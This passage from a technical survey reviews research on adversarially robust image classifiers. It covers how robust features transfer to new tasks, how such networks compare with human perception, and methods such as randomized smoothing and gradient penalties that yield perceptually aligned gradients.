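The advantage is large with a few hundred images and almost disappears with the full datasets. The pattern for the smallest subsets is reliable because each figure averages twenty runs. The full-data results come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. On four of the six full datasets, training from scratch did slightly better than transferring the robust network, and pretraining of either kind was of little use.

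A larger budget could also remove the benefit. The network trained with an L∞ budget of 8/255 did worse than the standard one on CIFAR-100 with 3,200 or more images, though it still did better on SVHN and KMNIST. Utrera and colleagues suggest that heavy perturbations destroy low-level features that ImageNet and CIFAR share. SVHN's house numbers and KMNIST's handwritten characters differ more from ImageNet, so fewer of the lost features would be useful for them.

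All six targets have low-resolution images, which is where Salman's group found the largest gains. Utrera's own explanation is that robust networks depend more on shape and less on texture. On Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the original textures with those of paintings, the robust network reached 64.2% after fine-tuning and the standard one 36.1%. On a version of Caltech-101 shrunk to 32 pixels, the figures were 83.7% and 79.1%. But weaker reliance on texture doesn't fully explain the better transfer, because adversarially trained networks also transferred better than networks that Salman and colleagues pretrained directly on Stylized ImageNet, on every dataset they compared.

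Utrera's group also trained a ResNet-50 on images with random Gaussian noise instead of adversarial perturbations. This network transferred better than the standard one but clearly worse than the adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training with a single PGD step gave nearly the same benefit as training with twenty. Transfer therefore seems to depend on the direction of the perturbation, but not on finding the worst possible perturbation.

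### Inherited robustness

A network that transfers well to clean images may not resist attacks on the new task. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) studied whether robustness transfers too. They froze the features of standard and robust networks, trained a new last layer on clean images only, and attacked the resulting networks with 20 PGD steps. The L∞ budget was 8/255 for networks trained on CIFAR and 5/255 for those trained on ImageNet.

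| Transfer | Clean, standard | Clean, robust | Robust accuracy, standard | Robust accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 83.05% | 72.05% | 0.00% | 17.70% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 49.66% | 41.59% | 0.00% | 11.63% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 90.49% | 88.33% | 0.01% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 72.84% | 68.88% | 0.05% | 15.21% |

The new networks had some robustness without any adversarial training on the new task, but far less than such training would give. For comparison, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images had a robust accuracy of 53.11%. The transferred networks' input gradients also resembled objects from the new classes, so readable gradients can carry over with the frozen features.

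Clean accuracy was lower with robust features in all four cases, which contradicts the 2020 results. Utrera and colleagues respond that Shafahi's ImageNet network was trained with an L∞ budget, while their own network, trained with an L2 budget of 3, transferred better than the standard one. But the norm cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Salman's group found that an L∞ budget of 4/255 also raised CIFAR-10 accuracy with frozen ResNet-50 features, from 78% to 93%. The standard baselines differ more than the robust results do. Shafahi's standard ResNet-50 reached 90.5% on CIFAR-10 with frozen features, about eleven points more than Salman's. Much of the 14-point gain in Salman's main table may therefore come from a weak baseline, perhaps because the groups prepared the images or trained the last layer differently.

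Retraining more of the network erases its robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last few layers of a robust CIFAR network on clean images, its robust accuracy hardly changed, but it dropped suddenly once they included more layers. To prevent this, they added a penalty for moving away from the original robust representation:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; L(w,\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|R_\theta(x) - R_{\text{robust}}(x)\|_2$$

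Here w stands for the weights of the new last layer and θ for those of the rest of the network. With almost no penalty, the network transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 had 89.1% clean accuracy and 0.6% robust accuracy. With λ at 0.005, it had 79.4% clean accuracy and 17.6% robust accuracy. This made it as robust as a network with frozen features and seven points more accurate on clean images, though still less accurate than a standard network.

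Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found a similar loss of robustness to noise, blur and other image corruptions in ResNet-50s trained on artificially corrupted photographs. These networks kept much of their advantage in object detection, but after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 they resisted corruption no better than an ordinary ResNet-50.

Frozen robust features are most useful when data is scarce and clean and robust accuracy both matter. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, Shafahi's group got higher clean and robust accuracy from frozen features than from adversarial training on the new task, whether that training started from scratch or from a robust ImageNet network. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy than frozen features did.

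### Self-supervised and image-text pretraining

The 2020 experiments compared robust networks with ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but researchers now often start from networks trained without class labels, such as self-supervised networks and CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. Recent work has examined how well these networks resist attacks and whether adversarial training can improve them.

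Image models trained without class labels can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared self-supervised and supervised ResNets on ImageNet and on new tasks with frozen features. Networks that were vulnerable on ImageNet tended to be vulnerable after transfer too. MoCo v3, the most robust self-supervised method, lost 54% of its performance on ImageNet under one type of attack and 56% on the new tasks.

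Adversarial training can make CLIP more robust on many datasets at once. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trained CLIP to match adversarially perturbed web images with their captions. Across 14 datasets, a medium-sized version averaged 56.1% accuracy on clean images and 33.6% under AutoAttack. The perturbation budget was 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

Robust training also seems to help CLIP judge visual similarity. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports consistent gains from robust CLIP encoders on BAPPS, a set of human judgements about which of two distorted images looks closer to an original. These gains are on inputs without adversarial perturbations, but the task closely matches what adversarial training trains a network to do.

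None of these results settles whether a robust ImageNet classifier would outperform CLIP or a good self-supervised network in ordinary classification. Salman's and Utrera's groups found an advantage over standard supervised training, which is clearest for low-resolution images and small training sets.

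## Comparisons with human observers

Better transfer shows that robust features are useful, but people may not use similar features. Experiments with human observers can test this directly, though "human-like" can mean three things in these experiments. A network shares people's sensitivities if the changes that alter its answer also alter theirs. It shares their invariances if people recognize the same object in images that the network represents identically. It shares their errors if both give the same wrong answer to the same image.

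A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might ignore every faint change to a photograph of a dog, as people do, but also label certain patterns of static as dogs. Such a network would have no excess sensitivity, but it would have an invariance that people lack. Adversarial training directly penalizes only excess sensitivity, because static lies far outside the norm ball around any photograph.

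### Changes that alter people's answers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether people are sensitive to image changes that mislead neural networks. They used photographs from the nine animal categories of Restricted ImageNet and four ResNet-50s, one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each network, they ran PGD to change the photographs so that the network misclassified them, then showed the changed photographs to people.

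The main tests allowed changes with an L2 size of up to 30. A change of 30 could shift every pixel value by about 20 brightness levels out of 255, and is ten times the middle training budget but less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. The researchers chose this range because they estimated that random changes of up to 30 do not affect people's answers. If a change within the range does alter the answers, the cause must be its direction rather than its size.

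The 119 participants worked online. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a blank screen, and the participant then chose one of nine labelled buttons with no time limit. A few trials showed only a blue triangle or circle. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often a participant answered without attending to the image, and corrected the results for this.

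Changes made with the standard network had almost no effect on people's answers. When changes made with the network trained at a budget of 3 reached a size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Changes of the same size made with the networks trained at budgets of 1 and 10 disrupted people's answers less. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on an unusually short glimpse.

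The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen category. With the budget-3 network and a change of 30, people picked the intended animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. The rate was 51% when the starting images were pictures of the same animals from outside the dataset, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet, and 70% for pure noise, although the noise produced unconvincing pictures for some categories. Changes made with the standard network did not steer people this way, and neither did blending in a photograph of the intended animal up to the same size of change.

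People were still less sensitive than the networks, needing image changes about twice as large to be equally disrupted. Gaziv's group measured this against a second network, trained the same way from a different random start, because an attack works unusually well on the network it was made for.

The paper's "wormholes" are short routes from an image of one category to an image of another. At a perturbation size of 30, the picture may really show the new category, so the experiment does not prove that small perturbations fool people. It does show that people's answers change along the directions that change a robust network's output, but not along those that change a standard network's. This is the best evidence for shared sensitivities, though mainly for ResNet-50s trained with an L2 budget. Perturbations from networks trained with an L∞ budget were significantly worse at steering people's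 answers.

### Where attacks fall in the image

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, also studied sensitivities, but asked which parts of an image an attack changes. They searched for the smallest L2 change that altered a network's answer, using 283 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared each change with a map from ClickMe, a project that collected people's judgements about which parts of an object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels, matter for recognizing it. They scored the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking pixels by how much the attack changes them gives the same order as ranking them by importance on the map, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed.

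It took larger changes to fool more accurate networks (a correlation of 0.70 across networks), but those changes matched the human maps less well (−0.53). The most accurate network, at 89.6%, had an average match score of −0.15, while one with 79.0% accuracy scored 0.38. Four adversarially trained ResNet-50s were partial exceptions to this trade-off. Fooling them took large changes, which overlapped moderately with the human maps, but the networks were relatively inaccurate. Attacks on them also altered the background at least as much as the object.

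The best overlap came from networks trained with the "neural harmonizer", which penalizes a network when its gradients differ from ClickMe maps. This is expected because attacks follow the gradient, and the researchers scored the attacks against the same kind of map. A harmonized ResNet-50 was about 14% more accurate than an adversarially trained one, but a smaller change to the image altered its output (14.69 compared with 23.95).

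These results qualify those of Gaziv and colleagues without contradicting them. The smallest change that alters a network's answer may fall partly on the background, while a change of 30 can be much larger and add parts of another animal. Linsley's group also trained its robust networks with L∞ budgets, which worked less well in Gaziv's experiment. Nobody viewed the attacked images in Linsley's study, so the overlap score measures only where a change falls, not how it would affect a person's answer. The attack took only three steps, so it may also have overstated how large a change each network could withstand.

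### Shape, texture and spatial frequency

Another way to study sensitivities is to find out which properties of an image determine the answer. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) compared people and networks on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gives the usual score:

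$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

If a network chooses the shape category for 30 images, the texture category for 70 and something else for 100, its shape bias is 30%. The score excludes the last 100 answers, so a network can score fairly well even if it recognizes little in the images.

People's shape bias is about 99%, while most networks score between 10% and 20%. Adversarial training brings networks closer to people on this measure. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found a strong shape bias in robust networks, which also outperformed standard ones on silhouettes and on images with altered textures.

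A network's cue-conflict score may not show how well it can use shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compares the score with a newer measure of sensitivity to shape. On the newer measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56, a network trained partly on stylized images scored 0.73, and three networks with improved training recipes scored 0.84 to 0.85. On one version of the cue-conflict test, the network trained on stylized images scored highest, at 0.37, while the three with improved recipes scored 0.20 to 0.22, no better than the ordinary network's 0.22. A network can apparently be sensitive to shape and still follow texture when the two disagree.

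Adversarial training makes networks less like people on a different test of sensitivity. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which spatial frequencies 14 people and 76 networks needed to recognize objects. Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness varies across an image, and is low for broad shapes and high for fine detail.

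1. Convert ImageNet photographs to grey and reduce their contrast to 20% of the original.
2. Add random noise confined to one of seven frequency bands, at one of several strengths. Each band is an octave wide, so its highest frequency is twice its lowest.
3. Ask the person or network to choose among 16 categories.
4. For each band, find the noise strength that lowers accuracy to 50%. The less noise this takes, the more the observer depends on that band.
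5. Fit a bell-shaped curve to the results and measure its width.

The curve for people was one octave wide, so they relied mainly on frequencies within a factor of two of one another. The networks' curves were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, or factors of about 5 to 63, so noise that people could ignore disrupted the networks. Among ResNet-50s that differed only in their adversarial training, larger budgets generally gave wider curves. However, the widest curve of all belonged to the network with an L2 budget of 1, not to those with budgets of 3 or 5.

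Some of the widening may come from the robust networks' lower clean accuracy, since a network that already misclassifies many grey, low-contrast photographs needs less noise in any band to fall to 50% accuracy. The experiment still shows that a network can resist adversarial changes without resisting random noise as humans do.

Across all the networks, those with narrower curves tended to have a stronger shape bias, and people had both the narrowest curve and the strongest bias. Adversarial training does not fit this pattern. It strengthens the shape bias, which makes a network more human-like, but it also widens the curve, which makes the network less human-like.

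### Model metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested invariances with model metamers. The search for a metamer resembles Engstrom's representation inversion, but it always starts from white noise and can match a photograph's activations at any stage of the network. Once one stage matches closely, all later stages match too, so the network gives the metamer and the photograph the same label.

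Feather's group checked each metamer before using it. By three measures, the match had to be far closer than that between random pairs of training images, and the network had to give the metamer the same label as the photograph. Groups of about 20 people then assigned each image to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. If a network has only invariances that people share, people should recognize its metamers from every stage.

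People's recognition of metamers declined from stage to stage in all ten standard networks and was close to chance by the last stage. Five of these networks had been trained on larger datasets than ImageNet. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for self-supervised networks, so training with class labels is not the cause of the decline.

The researchers tested five adversarially trained vision networks with different architectures and budgets, and people recognized the metamers of each significantly better than those of the corresponding standard network. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Smoothing the image during the search made a standard network's metamers easier to recognize, but not as easy as those of an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training also made most speech-recognition networks' metamers easier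 for listeners to recognize.

People still could not recognize all of the robust networks' late-stage metamers. The 16-way choice also makes recognition look better than it is, because a hint of the object may be enough to pick the right category. Nanda's participants did much better with robust reconstructions, but they chose from a few photographs that included the target, while Feather's participants had to name the category from the metamer alone.

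Something about adversarial training improves a network's invariances, but more robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its internal activations, and the other began with filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. People recognized the first network's metamers much more easily.

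Training networks on stylized images makes them rely more on shape, but their metamers were still as unrecognizable as those of standard networks.

Many of the remaining invariances are specific to one network. When people failed to recognize a network's metamers, other networks usually failed too, so the task itself cannot require those invariances. Consistent with this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that late-layer metamers of single networks were again unrecognizable, but that images matching several networks at once could look natural and recognizable if the search used a suitable optimization method. This worked for groups of standard networks as well as robust ones. Even standard networks may therefore share some human-like invariances, which each network's own invariances hide when it is tested alone.

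### How many images a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied invariances on a larger scale. They considered every image that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated how many independent directions this set extends in. To collect examples, they started from random noise, followed the gradient that raised the class probability, and stopped once it passed 90%. They then calculated

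$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where each λ is the variance of the examples along one direction. If the examples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. If almost all the variation is in one direction, d is close to 1.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so d can be at most 3,072. The table gives results for four of the 18 CIFAR-10 networks in the study. The figures in the last two rows are for the classes in which the researchers could recognize the examples.

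| Robust accuracy | Dimension d | Appearance of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | noise |
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | unrecognizable |
| 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | recognizable |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | recognizable |

The set of real photographs of one class has a dimension d of about 10. For the set of images that the most robust networks assign to a class, d averaged about 250 across all ten classes. Salvatore and colleagues call this difference "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Even a robust network would therefore classify vastly more images as dogs than people would.

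They argue that these large sets are also the reason adversarial examples exist. If a set extends in nearly every direction, it fills much of the space, and any image is likely to be close to it. For a simplified set shaped like an ellipsoid with d dimensions, in a space with D dimensions, they derived the expected squared distance from a random point:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2$$

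Here R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. When D is 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all dimensions. The 18 real networks followed the same trend. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and the search had to move further from the starting noise to reach them.

Scale and varied training data do not remove the problem. CLIP's sets had a dimension above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and the dimension was about the same for a prompt of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

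The comparison with people is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because the study had no human participants and used real photographs as a stand-in for human judgement. People also recognize dogs in drawings and in photographs with faint static. Adding a little static to a photograph in any of the 3,072 directions leaves the dog recognizable, so the set of images that people would accept as dogs also extends in every direction.

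The sampling method also affects the result. If a small change is enough to reach 90% confidence, the example keeps most of the random noise it started from, and noise varies in nearly every direction. The dimension and the distance are therefore not independent measurements. The threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly. The noise may need much more of an object added to it before a robust network reaches 90%. The study gives good evidence that standard networks assign high confidence to images close to noise, and that robust networks do so less easily, but it does not give a reliable ratio of the number of images a network would accept to the number people would accept.

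### Shared errors

Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same images wrong more often than their accuracies alone would predict. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared people with networks whose shape bias ranged from 20.5% to 81.4%, and found that networks with a stronger shape bias made more human-like errors on cue-conflict images. Robust networks might also make more human-like errors, given their shape bias, but this evidence is only indirect. The test counts only the shape category as correct, so any answer that follows texture is scored as an error. The relation between shape bias and human-like errors may be weaker for ordinary photographs.

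Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the errors of a robust network. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, a record at the time. The network misclassified the other 2,629 altered test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each classified these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the original versions.

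The people correctly labelled roughly 64% of the altered images, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the right label, or if one chose it with high confidence. They found 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object.

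For 39% of the invalid images (about 280), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. There are nine wrong answers to choose from, so this much agreement would be unlikely if people were guessing independently. Many of these images clearly showed an object of the wrong class. The shared errors therefore seem to occur because the attack added features that both the network and people associate with another class. But these images are only about a tenth of those the network got wrong. By the researchers' rule, 72% of its errors were on images that still showed the right object.

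Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would correctly classify 90.46% of all 10,000 altered test images. The estimate assumes that people would be right on every image that the network got right. It happens to be close to the ceiling of about 90% that the researchers predicted for robust accuracy, however large the network and its training set. The estimate does not measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network, and an attack designed to mislead people might fool them more often.

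The study was small, used only 32-pixel images, and relied on raters from the team that designed it. It had no standard network for comparison, so it cannot show that adversarial training increased the number of shared errors. Its clearest finding is that the benchmark counts an answer as wrong even when the altered image no longer shows the labelled object. Removing these invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, leaving a gap of about 17 percentage points.

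## Aligned gradients without adversarial training

Nearly all the robust networks in these comparisons were adversarially trained, so their human-like properties might come from that procedure and not from robustness itself. Researchers have tested this mainly for readable gradients, which they call perceptually aligned gradients (PAG). They usually change an image a long way along the network's gradient towards a chosen class and check whether it starts to look like that class.

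### Randomized smoothing

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, made a network robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over random noise:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,f(x+\eta)\,]$$

Here f is the base network, η is Gaussian noise added to every pixel value, and σ is the noise's standard deviation on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. To classify a photograph, one averages the base network's class probabilities over many noisy copies of it. The base network was trained on noisy photographs, without adversarial examples.

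Unlike adversarial training, smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. If the two highest average probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the prediction cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 size below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ at 0.5 and probabilities of 80% and 10%, the limit is about 0.53. A larger σ raises the limit but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy. Nobody can compute the average exactly for a deep network, so in practice the guarantee relies on a finite sample of noisy copies and holds only with high probability.

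Kaur's group smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 with σ at 0.5 and repeated the experiments of Santurkar and colleagues. They changed photographs towards a chosen class with 300 PGD steps and an L2 limit of 40. At each step, they estimated the gradient of the class's average logit from 20 noise samples:

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \nabla_x\, \mathrm{logit}_t(x+\eta_i)$$

The altered photographs took on recognizable features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. With a standard network, they only became grainier. Images generated from random seeds also resembled the intended class, but they often didn't form a coherent whole. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

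The researchers compared σ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At the smallest value, features of the target class were scattered around the image, while at the largest the search tended to produce a single object. Since a larger σ makes the smoothed network more robust, this suggests that more robustness gives more coherent images. However, a base network trained adversarially for smoothing did not give noticeably better images than one trained on noise alone, even though its robustness guarantees are much stronger.

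These results show that a network can have aligned gradients without adversarial training, but they do not isolate the cause. Unlike a standard network, the smoothed network learned from noisy images, and its gradient is an average over noisy copies of the input. Averaging can improve a gradient without changing the network. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) averages the loss gradient over perturbed inputs in privacy attacks, which brings the gradient closer to the directions that lead to images a generator can make.

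With one noise sample per step instead of 20, Kaur's images were only slightly less developed (a terrier had fewer ears). But each step presumably drew new noise, so a search of 300 steps would still have averaged over many samples. The paper does not include a standard base network with the same averaging, which would have been a useful comparison.

The strength of the noise probably matters too. At σ = 0.5, noise on a 224-by-224 colour image has a typical L2 size of about 194, almost five times the largest change the search could make. Random perturbations no larger than adversarial ones did not help in Feather's metamer experiments, so random noise may need to be far stronger than an adversarial perturbation to have a similar effect.

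### Small training budgets

The experiments in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) are relevant to how much robustness a network needs, if robustness matters. The paper adversarially trained the same wide ResNet architecture on CIFAR-10 with four L∞ budgets and attacked each network with ten PGD steps.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
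|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients of all four adversarially trained networks, even the one trained with a budget of 1/255, followed the content of the image. Attacking these networks with a budget of 32/255 often turned images into other classes, such as a cat into a dog or a frog into a deer. The same attack on the standard network only added noise.

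*Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) cites this kind of result as evidence that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. That is true for the usual attack of 8/255, against which the network with the smallest budget scored 4.5%. But the same network was fairly robust to changes smaller than 8/255. It scored 34% against changes four times as large as those in its training, while the standard network scored almost nothing. The experiment therefore shows that aligned gradients need little robustness, but not that they need none.

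A small budget may also make these gradients more useful. Aggarwal's group tested weakly supervised localization, in which a network trained only on class labels must draw a box around the object. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs, and counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together.

| Training budget, ResNet-50 | Correct species | Correct box | Both correct |
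|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.12% | 60.37% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.69% | 77.93% | 61.03% |
| 1 | 75.88% | 74.55% | 55.89% |
| 2 | 70.02% | 69.93% | 50.10% |

The smallest budget raised box accuracy by more than 17 points and lowered species accuracy by less than three. Its result was close to that of ADL, a method designed for localization, which got both the box and the species right for 62.29% of images with a slightly different network. Larger budgets made both the boxes and the species predictions worse, much as they reduced transfer to most datasets in the work of Salman and colleagues.

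The localization test had no comparison with random noise, but another of the group's tests suggests it needed one. In that test, the group trained networks on SVHN's house numbers and tested them on MNIST's handwritten digits without further training. Accuracy rose from 54.0% for the standard network to 76.0% for the one adversarially trained with a budget of 1/255. Training with Gaussian noise at the corresponding strength gave 74.7%, so almost all of the gain was possible without adversarial training.

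### Penalizing gradients on clean images

Smoothing still trains the base network on altered images. The gradient penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez used does not, but for years it seemed much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, returned to it with modern networks. They minimized

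$$0.8\,L(\theta,x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{s}\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1$$

where ε is 4/255 and s, which is 0.225, adjusts for the way the network rescales pixel values. The penalty uses the L1 norm because, for a linear loss, ε times that norm is the most an L∞ attack could add.

The researchers trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet and tested it with AutoAttack. The adversarial training in the comparison used three PGD steps.

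| Training | Clean | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% of the time per batch. This robustness seems real, although a penalty on gradients might only make the network hard to attack by following gradients. AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients, and doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks raised their success by only 0.02 percentage points. Adding further attacks raised it by 0.08 points. The gap to adversarial training did grow for larger perturbations.

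The gradients of the two robust networks look alike, and both resemble the photograph. Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors measured this resemblance by correlating the size of the loss gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there. Over 10,000 photographs, the average correlation was 0.57 for both robust networks and −0.44 for the standard one, whose gradient tended to be larger in flat regions. This is stronger evidence than a few printed examples, although edges are only part of what makes a picture recognizable.

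The method depends heavily on the network's activation function, the nonlinear operation that follows each weighted sum. ResNets normally use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Its sharp corner makes the gradient jump as the input changes, so adjusting the weights may not reduce the penalty reliably. GeLU is similar but curves smoothly. The researchers replaced ReLU with GeLU in a ResNet-50 and trained it by both methods.

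| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |

The choice hardly affects adversarial training but determines whether the gradient penalty works at all. This probably explains part of why gradient penalties disappointed earlier researchers. Training also failed if the optimizer did not adapt its step sizes or began with steps that were too large, which could have misled those researchers as well.

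### Training gradients to point towards a class

Noise, small budgets and gradient penalties all produce aligned gradients in networks that are robust to some degree. None of them shows whether alignment itself helps a network resist attacks. To find out, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers on clean images and rewarded gradients that pointed in a plausible direction:

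$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \sum_{c}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all classes c, f_c is the logit for class c, and g(x, c) is a stand-in for the direction that would make image x look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the stand-in point the same way, whatever their lengths. The objective therefore does not directly reward small gradients, a known source of robustness.

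Nobody knows the correct direction, so the researchers tried four proxies. The first three point from the image x towards a representative r of the class c, so g(x, c) = r − x.

- **One image:** r is an arbitrary training photograph of the class.
- **Class mean:** r is the average of the class's training photographs.
- **Nearest neighbour:** r is the photograph of the class closest to x in pixel distance, out of a limited sample.
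- **Diffusion:** g comes from a diffusion model, as the difference between its predictions with and without the class label.

The diffusion proxy needs a medium amount of noise. With too little, the two predictions are nearly identical, and with too much, the direction has little to do with the image. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) under AutoAttack, with budgets of 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞.

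| Training | ResNet clean | ResNet, L2 | ResNet, L∞ | ViT clean | ViT, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.87% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% | 78.06% | 15.47% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 78.98% | 13.73% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% | 79.00% | 13.91% |
| Diffusion | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 85.75% | 61.02% |
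| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 72.81% | 42.99% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 62.20% | 42.80% |

Every proxy made the networks much more robust. On the ResNet, the diffusion proxy came within about five points of L2 adversarial training against L2 attacks, but its clean accuracy was eight points lower. It did far better than adversarial training on the ViT, where adversarial training from scratch works poorly. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, its robust accuracy against L2 attacks was 66.0%, compared with 46.3% for adversarial training. The benefit was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with robust accuracy of 25.2% against L2 attacks and 5.5% against L∞ attacks.

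Raising λ made the altered images look more like the target class and made the networks more robust. Adding the objective to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, also raised its L∞ robust accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8%. The researchers conclude that the connection between alignment and robustness runs in both directions.

### Whether the proxies bring in robustness by another route

The objective may also make the classifier smoother, and that could make it robust whether or not anyone can recognize its gradients. Suppose the score for each class depends only on the distance to that class's representative, as in

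$$f_c(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-r_c\|_2^2, \qquad \nabla_x f_c(x) = r_c - x$$

This classifier has exactly the gradient that the one-image and class-mean proxies ask for. The difference between its scores for classes a and b is

$$f_a(x)-f_b(x) = (r_a-r_b)\cdot x + \text{constant}$$

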